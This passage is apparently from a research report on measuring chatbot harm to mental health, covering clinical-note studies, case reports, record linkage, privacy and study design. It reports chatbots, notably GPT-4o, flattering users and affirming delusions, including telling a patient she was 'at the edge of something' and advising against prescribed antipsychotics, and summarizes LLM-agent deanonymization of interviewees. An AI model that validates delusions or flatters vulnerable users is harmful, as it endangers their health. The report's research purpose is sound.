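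The Vanderbilt team could find only cases of psychosis, because it excluded everyone without that diagnosis. In Denmark, the potential harm to 27 of the 38 patients was something other than worsened delusions, and a search like Vanderbilt's would have missed most of them. The Vanderbilt team also had no category for people whom a chatbot had helped. Neither search could find people who never sought psychiatric care.

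The other large gap in clinical records is the conversation itself. A nurse may write that a patient asked ChatGPT about ways to hurt himself, but not whether it gave him a crisis line or instructions. Anyone trying to work out which chatbot behaviour to change needs that information. Notes also rarely include the model version, the hours of use or the date the chats began.

### Whether most cases go unrecorded

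In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says his study shows "only the tip of the iceberg", because his team could find only cases that staff had written down. The number of notes describing potential harm rose over time, and he expects many more. He says part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

Other psychiatrists have seen fewer cases than they expected. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and a co-author of the scheme that Vanderbilt used, expected many patients when the news stories began. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the situation in emergency departments and clinics looks "very different" from press reports.

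Østergaard is almost certainly right that the notes miss most chatbot use. They mention it for about one patient in 430. If only a tenth of the 54,000 Danish patients used a chatbot during those years, which is probably conservative for the later part of the period, the notes recorded it for about 2% of those 5,400 users.

Staff are more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to be making someone ill, so the notes may miss less than 98% of the harm. The true number of harmful cases would be 76 if staff recorded half of them, and about 1,600 if they recorded harmful use as rarely as harmless use. The Danish data fit both figures.

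Publicity about "AI psychosis" can't easily explain the Danish rise. The search ended in June 2025, and the earliest press reports of delusional users cited in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) are from May of that year. Ordinary familiarity with ChatGPT could have made staff more likely to mention it, though. Østergaard, who works at a hospital in the region, had also been warning since 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, so his colleagues may have been alert to such cases earlier than most. The Vanderbilt search includes almost a year of heavy media coverage, so publicity may well account for more of the cases there.

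Torous's experience doesn't refute Østergaard either. If Vanderbilt's true number were ten times what the notes contain, it would be 280 patients in about 40 months, or seven a month across the medical centre. A single psychiatrist might see one or two a year and probably wouldn't call that a wave. Torous's experience does count against the idea that chatbots are sending large numbers of people to emergency departments.

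*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes Shaddy Saba, a social worker at New York University, as saying that clinicians who don't ask about chatbot use are "flying blind". A clinic could learn much more about this use by asking every patient the same questions for a few months. Comparing the answers with their older notes would show what share of use, and of apparent harm, the notes had missed.

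A clinician who asks only "Do you use a chatbot for your mental health?" would probably miss many people whose conversations ended in delusion or psychosis but began with another request, such as help with a spreadsheet. The founder of the Human Line Project, the support organisation that supplied some of the logs in the Stanford study of delusional spirals, estimates that only about 5% of such conversations began with someone seeking therapy. The project has collected almost 450 stories, but people choose to send them in, so the true figure could be quite different.

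Karthik Sarma and his colleagues at UCSF are developing a questionnaire about chatbot use. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* describes it as similar to the ones doctors use for gambling or alcohol. It asks whether people have tried to stop and failed, whether they can still finish tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to friends and family, and whether they think it is conscious. If clinics stored the answers as scores, researchers wouldn't need to search clinical notes for misspelled chatbot names.

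### When doctors read the chats

Sarma also describes a patient who worries constantly about her health. She tells ChatGPT about an ache, and it replies that the ache sounds normal but that she should call a doctor if certain worse symptoms appear. She asks the same question 20 times a day and gets the same answer, which may be making her anxiety worse. An expert rating the replies one at a time would approve of every one, and a note saying "uses ChatGPT for reassurance" wouldn't show how often she asks, so the problem is visible only in the full log.

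The UCSF case report by Pierre and colleagues shows what a log can add after a psychotic episode. The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD. She started using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She asked it mundane questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

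During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were starting to appear. As she became more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

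A reader could have learned from the hospital's notes alone that she had a delusion involving ChatGPT. The log also shows that she brought up the idea, and that the chatbot partly resisted it at first and then encouraged her. Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea arose only during the night of heavy use and that "there was no precursor". He must be relying partly on her account, because a log can't show what someone was thinking before she started typing.

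After her first admission, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost more sleep because of a flight, again came to believe that she was in contact with her brother, and was readmitted. This time the delusion arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot.

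That is some evidence that lost sleep and stimulants were enough on their own, but it is weaker because a person who has had one psychotic episode is more likely to have another, and her second delusion took its subject from the first. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped form her delusions the first time, but they accept that its role might have been more coincidental than causal, which can't be determined from one patient.

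A British case connects a chatbot's advice to a particular medical decision. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. When emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, he refused it, partly because of what a chatbot had told him. The transcript he later gave the doctors contains advice against olanzapine, along with some sensible suggestions, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

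ChatGPT may not have caused him to refuse olanzapine. He agreed to take it once he was on the ward, then refused it again some weeks later, while his care plan still restricted his use of chatbots. He may simply have disliked the drug. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken were the more likely cause of his illness. They had only one of his chats, so they couldn't check whether he had told the chatbot elsewhere to be supportive.

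Doctors often see these logs only by chance. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had been ill for only a week when her parents brought her to hospital, so the chats began long before the obvious symptoms. She also had a fever and a cold, so her illness may have had a physical cause. If her parents hadn't looked at the phone, her doctors might not have known about the chatbot.

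### The UCSF and Stanford study

Case reports start with a striking patient and then look for the chats. UCSF and Stanford are trying to collect logs from psychiatric patients more generally, in a project UCSF announced in January 2026. The researchers will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records to learn how chatbot use may affect the course of their illness (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*).

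By fall 2026 the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry clinics to send in their logs, according to UCSF Magazine. The team has not announced any results. Sarma wants to know whether people write differently, or write more or less, when they are depressed, manic or psychotic. He also plans to look closely at conversations that seem unusual or unsafe. He suggests that if the team finds reliable signs of a crisis, companies could use them to restrict a user's access or alert a child's parents.

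In this design, the hospital has dated outcomes, and researchers don't depend on clinicians having asked about chatbots because patients supply their own logs. The researchers can therefore match each log to the patient's medical record. Many people with depression or bipolar disorder attend a clinic for years and are well for much of that time, so the team could compare a patient's chats before a relapse with chats from when the same patient was well. This would remove differences between people, such as age or how much they like to write, from the comparison.

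If Nadia became a patient at one of these clinics after September, she could send in all her chatbot conversations since March. The researchers might find that she began writing to the chatbot at three in the morning two weeks before she first mentioned a plot. That change would be a useful warning sign, whatever had caused her illness.

It is harder to tell from this study whether the chatbot's agreement made her worse. The patients who send in logs may not include many with similar suspicions whose chatbots disagreed with them, and the study won't include people who had the same worries but never needed a psychiatrist.

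## Matching chat accounts to health records

When a patient sends her clinic her own chat log, the clinic knows whose it is. But in a study of a million users, researchers would have to find each user in hospital or death records by comparing names, birth dates, email addresses and phone numbers. They would miss some users who are in those records and link some users' chats to a stranger's illness or death.

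### Identifiers in a chat account

OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information among the data the company collects with an account. A hospital usually has a patient's name, birth date, address and phone number, and often an email address. The simplest way to link account and hospital records is exact matching, which requires the chosen identifiers to be identical. British researchers connect a person's hospital admissions this way, using combinations of health-service number, date of birth, sex and postcode, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*. Exact matching seldom links records from different people, because two people rarely share a full set of identifiers. But it misses many true matches, since a single typing error or blank field prevents a link.

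An email address is the best single identifier for matching a chat account to a hospital record, if both use the same address. But a user may have given the hospital a work address and signed up for the chatbot with an old personal one. A birth date alone is nearly useless, because about 50 people in a million users will share it.

Matching accounts to death records has stricter requirements. The CDC, the public-health agency that runs the National Death Index, searches for a person only if researchers supply one of three combinations: a first and last name with a Social Security number, a first and last name with the month and year of birth, or a Social Security number with a full birth date and sex. An email address or phone number can't substitute for any of these details. Nadia's account would qualify if she had used her real name and birthday, but not if she had used a nickname. The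 search returns only possible matches, so researchers have to decide which are correct.

Even a correct match can miss some of a person's conversations or include someone else's. Chatterji and colleagues count logged-in ChatGPT users by email address and expect the total to exceed the number of people, because some people have several accounts. If Nadia kept a separate account for her worries about her colleagues, researchers who matched only her work account would miss those conversations. If a family of four shared one paid subscription, all four people's chats would be joined to the health record of whoever pays.

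People have also been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024. OpenAI counts these users by browser cookie, so it counts someone who clears her cookies as a new user, and researchers have no name to look up.

If errors in matching chats to people are unrelated to health, they will usually make any link between chatbot behaviour and illness look weaker than it is. But a user might log out because she thinks someone is watching her, and then nobody can predict whether the error will make the link look weaker or stronger. Matching will probably also work better for paying customers, because they have to give card details and often a billing address.

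### Weighing partial agreement

Probabilistic matching tolerates some errors by giving each identifier a score. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory in 1969. For each field, researchers estimate two probabilities: m, the chance that two records of the same person agree, and u, the chance that records of two different people agree. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* gives the resulting scores, or weights, which are written here with base-2 logarithms:

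agreement weight = log₂(m / u)

disagreement weight = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Suppose that researchers compare Nadia's hospital record with a million chat accounts, one of which is hers. They use only two fields, with these invented but plausible values:

| Field | m | u | Weight if the same | Weight if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.2 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |

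An account that matches Nadia's surname and birth date scores 24.0. Among a million strangers' accounts, we would expect about 0.05 to match on both by chance, while her own account has an 85.5% chance of matching, so the odds are about 17 to 1 that the account is hers. An account with her birth date but a different surname scores only 10.9. The odds are about 500 to 1 against it being hers, even though she may have married and changed her surname since opening it. Comparing phone numbers or postcodes as well would help a great deal.

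Researchers can refine the weights by using a separate u for each name. In a small example from *Probabilistic record linkage*, agreement on "Smith" multiplies the odds of a match by 1.6, while agreement on the rarer "Sayers" multiplies them by 5. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which isn't true within families. If Nadia had a twin brother, his account would also score 24.0.

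Researchers then link pairs scoring above a high threshold, reject those scoring below a low one, and have a person check the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this kind of rule leaves the fewest uncertain pairs for any chosen error rates, as *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains.

Comparing each of a million accounts with each of 50,000 patients would take 50 billion comparisons. To avoid that, researchers usually compare only records that already share some detail. *Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets* describes this shortcut, which is called blocking. Year of birth, a natural choice for hospital patients, would work badly for chatbot users, because teenagers who gave an earlier year in order to sign up would never be compared with their own health records.

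### Matching without exchanging lists

A hospital with a list of psychiatric patients and a chatbot company with a list of users shouldn't send each other those lists, but they can use cryptography to find the people who are on both.

One method uses a hash function, which turns an email address into a fixed-length string. The same address always produces the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for the same strings. To prevent this, the hospital and the company mix the same secret key into the function and send their strings to a third party that doesn't have the key, which can see which strings match but not whose they are.

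Keyed hashes allow only exact matching, because changing one letter of a name changes the whole hash. To tolerate errors, researchers can hash several combinations of fields, or encode the letter pairs in a name as a pattern of ones and zeros called a Bloom filter. Similar names produce similar patterns, so a computer can score how closely two names match, as in *An Improved Chinese String Comparator for Bloom Filter Based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*. However, common names produce common patterns, which an attacker may be able to guess.

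Private set intersection removes the need for a shared key. In a simple version, both parties convert each email address x into a number h(x). The company chooses a secret number a and the hospital chooses a secret number b. The company sends h(x)^a for each user, and the hospital raises each of these to the power b. The hospital sends h(y)^b for each patient, and the company raises each of those to the power a. They do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. Because

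(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a,

an address on both lists ends up as the same number, and addresses on only one list stay hidden.

Whoever sees the final matches still learns something about those people. If the hospital's list contains only psychiatric patients, a company that sees Nadia among the matches learns that she is a psychiatric patient. The hospital would learn that Nadia uses ChatGPT, which is much less sensitive. The matches should therefore go to the hospital or a separate research environment, not to the company.

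### How wrong matches distort a death rate

Even a small error rate matters when the outcome is rare, as with classifiers that look for users in crisis. Suppose researchers study a cause of death that kills 14 in 100,000 people a year, roughly the American suicide rate. They search a file of these deaths for a million users, 140 of whom have died from that cause. Their matching finds 90% of the true deaths but also wrongly matches one living user in 10,000 to a death. The researchers will count 126 true deaths and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the users they count as dead will be alive.

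Suppose that another million users have a chatbot that doubles the risk. The researchers find 252 of these users' 280 deaths and add another 100 false ones. They compare 352 deaths with 226 and get a ratio of about 1.56 instead of 2.

Missed deaths alone would not have caused this, since 252 divided by 126 is still 2. The false matches cause it by adding the same number of imaginary deaths to both groups. A stricter threshold can therefore give a better answer even if it loses more true deaths:

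| | 90% found, 1 in 10,000 falsely matched | 80% found, 1 in 100,000 falsely matched |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted at ordinary risk | 126 true + 100 false | 112 true + 10 false |
| Deaths counted at doubled risk | 252 true + 100 false | 224 true + 10 false |
| Apparent ratio | 1.56 | 1.92 |

Missed deaths bias the comparison if researchers miss a larger share of deaths in one group than in the other. For example, users at doubled risk might sign up under nicknames more often, so that researchers find only 70% of their deaths but 90% of the other group's. The measured ratio would then fall from 2 to 1.56, even with no false matches.

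Researchers could measure some of this error by searching for the same users among deaths from a year before any of them had opened an account. Every match would be wrong, so the search would give a rough false-match rate to subtract from both groups. They could also check the chat logs. If an account is still in use three weeks after the user's recorded death, the match is probably false, unless a relative has taken over the account.

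### OpenAI's data clean room

OpenAI has already joined ChatGPT accounts to personal information from outside the company. It did so for a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues of how people in different jobs use ChatGPT. An outside vendor assembled employment and education categories from public sources for about 130,000 users. The researchers analyzed the records in a data clean room, a controlled system that joins two parties' records and releases only approved group-level results.

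The researchers wrote the code for each analysis in advance, and six coauthors and then the vendor had to approve it. The vendor accepted only code that reported on groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, they would have been hidden in the results or counted in a broader group such as medical professionals. Neither party could view or export the other's individual records, and the vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

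With this arrangement, researchers found that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. A provider can therefore link accounts to outside personal data without revealing any individual's details to its own researchers. The sample had the same kinds of exclusions as OpenAI's message studies and included only people whose job the vendor could find, so it may not represent ChatGPT's users in general.

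Health records would need more protection than job titles. The employment data were already public, and a wrong job title does little harm, but a leaked diagnosis can lead to someone losing a job or a marriage. Chatterji and colleagues worked under OpenAI's privacy policy and had approval from Harvard's ethics board. A hospital would generally also need each patient's permission, or a review board's decision to waive it, before linking their records to other data. Six of the paper's seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI, including at least five of the six who approved the code. That is tolerable for a study of occupations, but if the study is about whether ChatGPT harms people, someone outside the company should decide which analyses run.

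The minimum group size would also cause difficulty if it applied to deaths, because researchers could not report any group with fewer than 100 of them. At 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, 100 deaths take about 714,000 person-years. OpenAI's 130,000 users would have produced about 18 deaths in a year. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach 100, but a study of volunteers almost certainly couldn't. A more workable rule would apply the minimum to everyone in the group rather than to those who died, and call for releasing a risk ratio with its margin of error instead of exact counts.

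### Patients who linked their own accounts

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania avoided most of the matching problem by asking people for both sets of records at once. *Linking social media and medical record data* (Padrez, Ungar and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff approached 5,256 patients in an emergency department, of whom 2,717 used Facebook or Twitter. Of those users, 1,432 joined the study, and 1,008 of them agreed to let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. These 1,008 people were 71% of participants and 19% of everyone approached. They were slightly younger than those who refused and more likely to post every day.

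In *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, a research assistant went through a written consent form with each patient. Patients sharing Facebook data then logged in to their accounts and added an app, which showed another screen listing the data it would collect. Researchers didn't have to calculate a match weight because each patient was present with both their phone and their hospital file.

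*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used data from the same project after it had grown. By then 2,903 of 11,224 patients had agreed, but only 1,175 managed to log in to Facebook, so some of the loss probably came from forgotten passwords rather than privacy worries. The team picked 114 patients who had written enough before their first recorded diagnosis of depression. It compared each patient's posts from before the diagnosis date with posts from before the same date by five patients who had no such diagnosis.

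A model trained on these posts had an AUC of 0.69, meaning that if researchers picked one patient with depression and one without at random, the model would rate the one with depression as more likely to have it 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The AUC was 0.72 using only the last six months of posts from patients who had written enough, and 0.62 about three months before the diagnosis. This accuracy is similar to how well screening questionnaires match diagnoses in medical records, but it isn't good enough to diagnose anyone.

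*Google search histories of patients presenting to an emergency department*, by Asch, Asch and colleagues, is the closest precedent to chat logs. Although people search for things they wouldn't post on Facebook, 165 of the 334 people who had Google accounts and were willing to take part agreed to share their searches and medical records. None of the 103 participants in the final sample removed anything. Health made up 6% of their searches overall and 15% in the week before they came to the hospital. One patient had searched for "how big is a walnut" and then for what a fibrous tumour is. Her medical record showed that doctors had earlier told her she had a walnut-sized fibrous tumour, and neither source alone would have shown how little she had understood.

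| | Facebook and Twitter (Padrez) | Facebook (Eichstaedt) | Google searches (Asch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients approached | 5,256 | 11,224 | 703 |
| Agreed to link records | 1,008 (19%) | 2,903 (26%) | 165 (23%) |
| Supplied usable data | Not comparable | 1,175 (10%) | 103 (15%) |

If chatbot users behaved similarly, a hospital would have to approach roughly 34,000 to 48,000 patients to get 5,000 usable logs. The search study missed searches made while logged out and may have included those of other people using the same device, and data from chat accounts would have the same problems. The search export also didn't show what Google displayed in response, whereas a chat log includes the replies.

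*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) later exposed weaknesses in this kind of research. It examined models trained on indirect signs of mental illness rather than clinical diagnoses. The models did well on data like their training data but poorly on clinically diagnosed patients, according to *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025). This is a good argument for linking chats to health records. A classifier that labels someone "depressed" from her chats may be detecting how depressed people are expected to write, and researchers who used its label as the health outcome would miss the mistake.

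Medical records are imperfect too. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that a depression code may only reflect a patient's account of her past. The first code in a single health system's files can also come years after the illness began. In a chatbot study, Nadia's conversations could therefore appear to precede her illness even if they came after it started.

A model may also work for some people and not for others. A 2024 study led by Sunny Rai found that a model trained on white participants' Facebook posts predicted depression much better for white people than for Black people, with correlations of 0.392 and 0.132 respectively (Healio, 2024). Squared, these correlations mean the model accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression among white participants and 2% among Black participants. Training on Black participants' posts didn't fix the disparity. Rai suggested in Penn Today that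 the team might need more data, or that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media.

De Freitas (2024) replied in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the public setting could explain the result, and that people may reveal more to a chatbot because it seems less judgemental. That is plausible, and 70% of the patients in the study by Eichstaedt and colleagues were Black, so classifiers won't necessarily perform poorly for Black users. Anyone using a classifier on linked chats should still report its accuracy separately for different groups.

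All these studies used people's words to predict illness. None tested whether Facebook or Google had made anyone ill, so they are better precedents for collecting linked data than for studying how a chatbot's replies affect users' health.

### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers can delete names and account numbers after joining a transcript to a medical record, but a reader may still recognise the person. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out about 87% of Americans. A long conversation contains far more personal detail, and language models have made that detail easy to use for identifying someone.

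Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, and researchers then identified some of the participants. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers, and identified six of 24. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified nine of 33, although they had to judge the matches by hand. Their attack on online profiles cost between $1 and $4 a person.

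*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) verified 43 matches across all 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including some that narrow the interviewee down to a small group. At the same rates, a linked study of 5,000 people would expose roughly 170 to 210 of them.

Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so that they could check every answer. They then took a sample of the interviews in which models had identified the person, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of this sample. Some models identified the person in 15% to 28% of the full set without searching the web, so disconnecting a research computer from the internet doesn't fully prevent identification.

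People with public web pages are easier to identify than most patients, but Nadia has no published papers. The likelier threat to her is still a colleague who recognises her story. Linking her chats to her health records would make that easier, because he could match her hospital dates to her two weeks' absence in September. It would also make being recognised more damaging, because he would learn her diagnosis and medication as well as what she had said about him.

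Researchers often disguise dates by shifting all of a patient's records by the same random number of days, which preserves the order of events. This works less well with chats, because readers can work out the shift if a user mentions an election result or a storm. They might also work it out from the model version, since companies announce when they release new models. Researchers could remove such details, but they need the model version to find out which chatbot did what.

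The Pennsylvania teams didn't publish their linked data. Asch and colleagues withheld the searches because they might identify someone, and Eichstaedt and colleagues treated even the Facebook posts as protected health information after linking them to medical records. Instead, they published average levels of each topic and word category for patients with and without depression. A chatbot study could similarly publish average rates of agreement or reassurance, and let other researchers check the original transcripts inside a secure research environment.

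## How many people a study needs and whom to compare

A study that links chat accounts to health records can have excellent data on thousands of users and still include too few deaths or hospital admissions to show an effect. The number of users needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the chatbot changes the risk, and it rises steeply if few users experience the chatbot behaviour being studied.

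### The numbers for suicide

About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. The age-adjusted rate was 14.1 in 2023 (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*) and 13.7 in 2024 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*, using CDC data). It has probably changed little since, because the provisional count for 2025 is 48,789 suicides, compared with 48,824 in 2024 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

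Suppose that a highly sycophantic chatbot doubles the risk, from 14 to 28 per 100,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If λ₀ is the ordinary rate and λ₁ is the rate among exposed users, each of two equal groups needs

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₀) / (λ₁ − λ₀)²

person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

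T = 7.84 × 0.00042 / 0.00014² = 168,000.

The study would therefore have to follow 168,000 exposed and 168,000 unexposed people for a year. If false matches were as common as in the worse of the two matching examples, it would need about 285,000 people in each group.

In practice, the groups won't be equal if researchers simply follow everyone. If there are k unexposed users for each exposed one, the exposed group needs

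T₁ = 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₀/k) / (λ₁ − λ₀)².

If 1% of users are exposed, k is 99 and T₁ is about 113,000. To include that many exposed people, a study would need to follow about 11 million users for a year. About 32 of the exposed users would die by suicide, instead of the 16 expected at the ordinary rate, so the study's result would depend on detecting a difference of about 16 deaths.

By comparison, the 981 people who completed the 28-day OpenAI–MIT trial contributed about 75 person-years. At the ordinary suicide rate, researchers would expect 0.01 suicides in that time, so they would have to run the trial about 95 times to expect one.

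Even 11 million is probably too low. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns in its guidance on cohort studies that power calculations are "essentially approximate" and that real data often vary more than the formulas assume. The chatbot might also raise the risk by much less than 100%.

### Commoner outcomes

Far more people attempt suicide than die by it. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 2.2 million American adults attempted suicide in 2024, or roughly 8 in 1,000. Psychiatric admissions are also much more common than suicides, and the table uses an assumed rate of 5 per 1,000 users a year.

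A depression questionnaire needs even fewer people, because everyone who answers it contributes a score. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups of equal size takes 2 × 7.84 / d² people in each group. The table uses a d of 0.2, which is within the range of improvements that Ash's users reported.

| Outcome and effect | People in each of two equal groups | All users, if 1% are exposed |
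|---|---|---|
| Suicide, risk up by 30% | 1.4 million | 82 million |
| Suicide, risk doubled | 168,000 | 11 million |
| Psychiatric admission, risk doubled | 4,700 | 315,000 |
| Suicide attempt, risk doubled | 2,900 | 197,000 |
| Depression score, 0.2 standard deviations worse | 390 | 20,000 |

All the figures assume a year of follow-up, or one score per person, and that nobody drops out.

A provider can greatly reduce the numbers in the last column by scoring its logs first. It could screen 470,000 consenting users, find the 4,700 who received the most sycophantic replies, and follow them along with 4,700 others. Researchers would then need health records for 9,400 people instead of 315,000.

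Researchers can also recruit people who are already at high risk. *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* describes a cohort of American adults with current suicidal thoughts who agreed to share their Google searches. During the study, the team began requiring a past suicide attempt, aiming for a sample in which half had made an attempt within the past year and another quarter had made one earlier. If 10% of such people would attempt suicide in a year and a sycophantic chatbot doubled that rate, about 235 people in each group would be enough. The result might not apply to people like Nadia, who had no such history when she started chatting.

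Studying more common outcomes still leaves a gap in the evidence about rare ones such as suicide. A chatbot could make thousands of people slightly sadder without driving anyone to suicide, and it could harm a few people without changing the average, as could have happened in the Ash study.

### Starting from the people who fell ill

A case-control study starts with the outcome and looks back at what came before it. Researchers use a registry to identify chatbot users who died by suicide (the cases). For each case, they choose perhaps four users of the same age, sex and region who were alive on the day that person died (the controls). They then compare the case's chats with the controls' chats from the same period before that day.

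If 1% of controls used a highly sycophantic chatbot and exposure doubles the odds of suicide, a case-control study needs about 1,800 cases and 7,100 controls. That is slightly more suicides than the 11-million-user study would contain, which is about 1,600. But researchers would have to score about 9,000 logs instead of 11 million, which matters a great deal if clinicians will check the scores or if each log needs separate legal permission.

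The study needs logs that reach back well before the death, and the provider may have deleted them by the time researchers ask. According to Ahmad and colleagues, final national death statistics typically come out 11 months after the end of the calendar year. A researcher who waits for them would learn of a January death almost two years after it happened. A provider could prevent this loss of data by preserving the logs of a random sample of consenting users in advance, but the sample would have to be very large to contain enough suicides.

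The method works only if the controls' logs represent how chatbots treat the kind of users the cases came from. It fails if the two groups are recruited differently. Suppose that bereaved families hand over the dead users' logs, while the controls are volunteers who enjoy their chatbot and have nothing embarrassing in their logs. Any difference between the groups might then come more from who volunteered than from what the chatbots did. Moore and colleagues collected 19 logs from cases and none from controls.

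### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can also use each person as their own control. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the outcome and check whether it occurred during periods of exposure more often than chance would predict. *Death following partner bereavement* used this method and describes the question as "when?" rather than "who?"

*A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series* gives the underlying model. During period k, the expected number of events for person i is

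λᵢₖ = tᵢₖ × exp(φᵢ + βxᵢₖ),

where t is the length of the period, x is 1 if the person was exposed and 0 if not, and φ covers everything stable about the person, such as genes, childhood and personality. For someone with one event, the probability that it fell in the exposed time is

r × t₁ / (r × t₁ + t₀),

where r is exp(β), the factor by which exposure multiplies the risk, and t₁ and t₀ are the lengths of the exposed and unexposed time. φ has cancelled out, so researchers never have to measure it.

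Suppose that everyone in the study was admitted once during a year in which their chatbot was highly sycophantic for three months. If the sycophancy made no difference, a quarter of the admissions would fall in those months. If it doubled the risk, 40% would. Distinguishing 25% from 40% takes about 70 admitted people, a realistic number for a large hospital.

The method needs a timestamped log for the whole year, including the months after the admission. It also needs sycophancy to vary over time, because a user whose chatbot flatters her equally every month adds no information to the estimate.

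Researchers have already linked internet searches to health events. For *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders*, patients aged 15 to 30 shared their timestamped Google searches, and researchers took the dates of their psychiatric admissions from medical records. They focused on the three months before each admission. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* matched searches to suicide attempts dated using a standard interview. A chatbot study could collect its data in much the same way.

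*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a British study of shingles, sets out the method's three assumptions. One event must not change the chance of another, although researchers can avoid this problem by counting only each person's first event if the event is rare. The event must not change later exposure, and it must not end the observation period.

A psychiatric admission would probably change later chatbot use. Nadia might not have her phone on the ward, and her doctors might tell her to stay away from chatbots afterwards. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* explains the resulting bias using COVID-19 vaccination. If people with flu postpone their vaccination, few flu cases appear just before vaccination, so flu looks too common afterwards. In the same way, a chatbot would look too dangerous if people gave it up after an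 admission, and too safe if they turned to it for comfort.

*Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer events in the 28 days before vaccination and treated those days as a separate period. This is sensible, but simulations suggest that leaving out such a period can overcorrect.

Death creates a bigger problem because it ends the log, leaving no later chats to compare. The bereavement study avoided this because researchers could still see when someone's partner died, even after that person's own death. *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures* describes a method for events with high mortality, but the method was developed for vaccines, which people receive on a few dates. It would be harder to apply to chatbot replies, which change every day. For suicide, a case-crossover study is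 probably better because it uses only chats from before the death, comparing the final fortnight with earlier fortnights in the same person's log. It will mislead if the chatbot was becoming more sycophantic for everyone, since the final fortnight would then look worse even if the replies had done no harm.

Neither method removes confounding by things that change, such as Nadia's quarrel with her manager. Researchers can look for such confounding by repeating the analysis with an outcome the chatbot can't plausibly affect, such as appendicitis. If sycophantic months are also associated with appendicitis, something is wrong with the study.

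### Using the dates when models change

A model update changes a chatbot's replies for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. The best-known example is OpenAI's release of a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

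To study this, researchers would need only the dates on which each account was active and the model it used, not the text of any chats. They could then compare admissions or deaths in the days after 25 April with those in earlier and later weeks.

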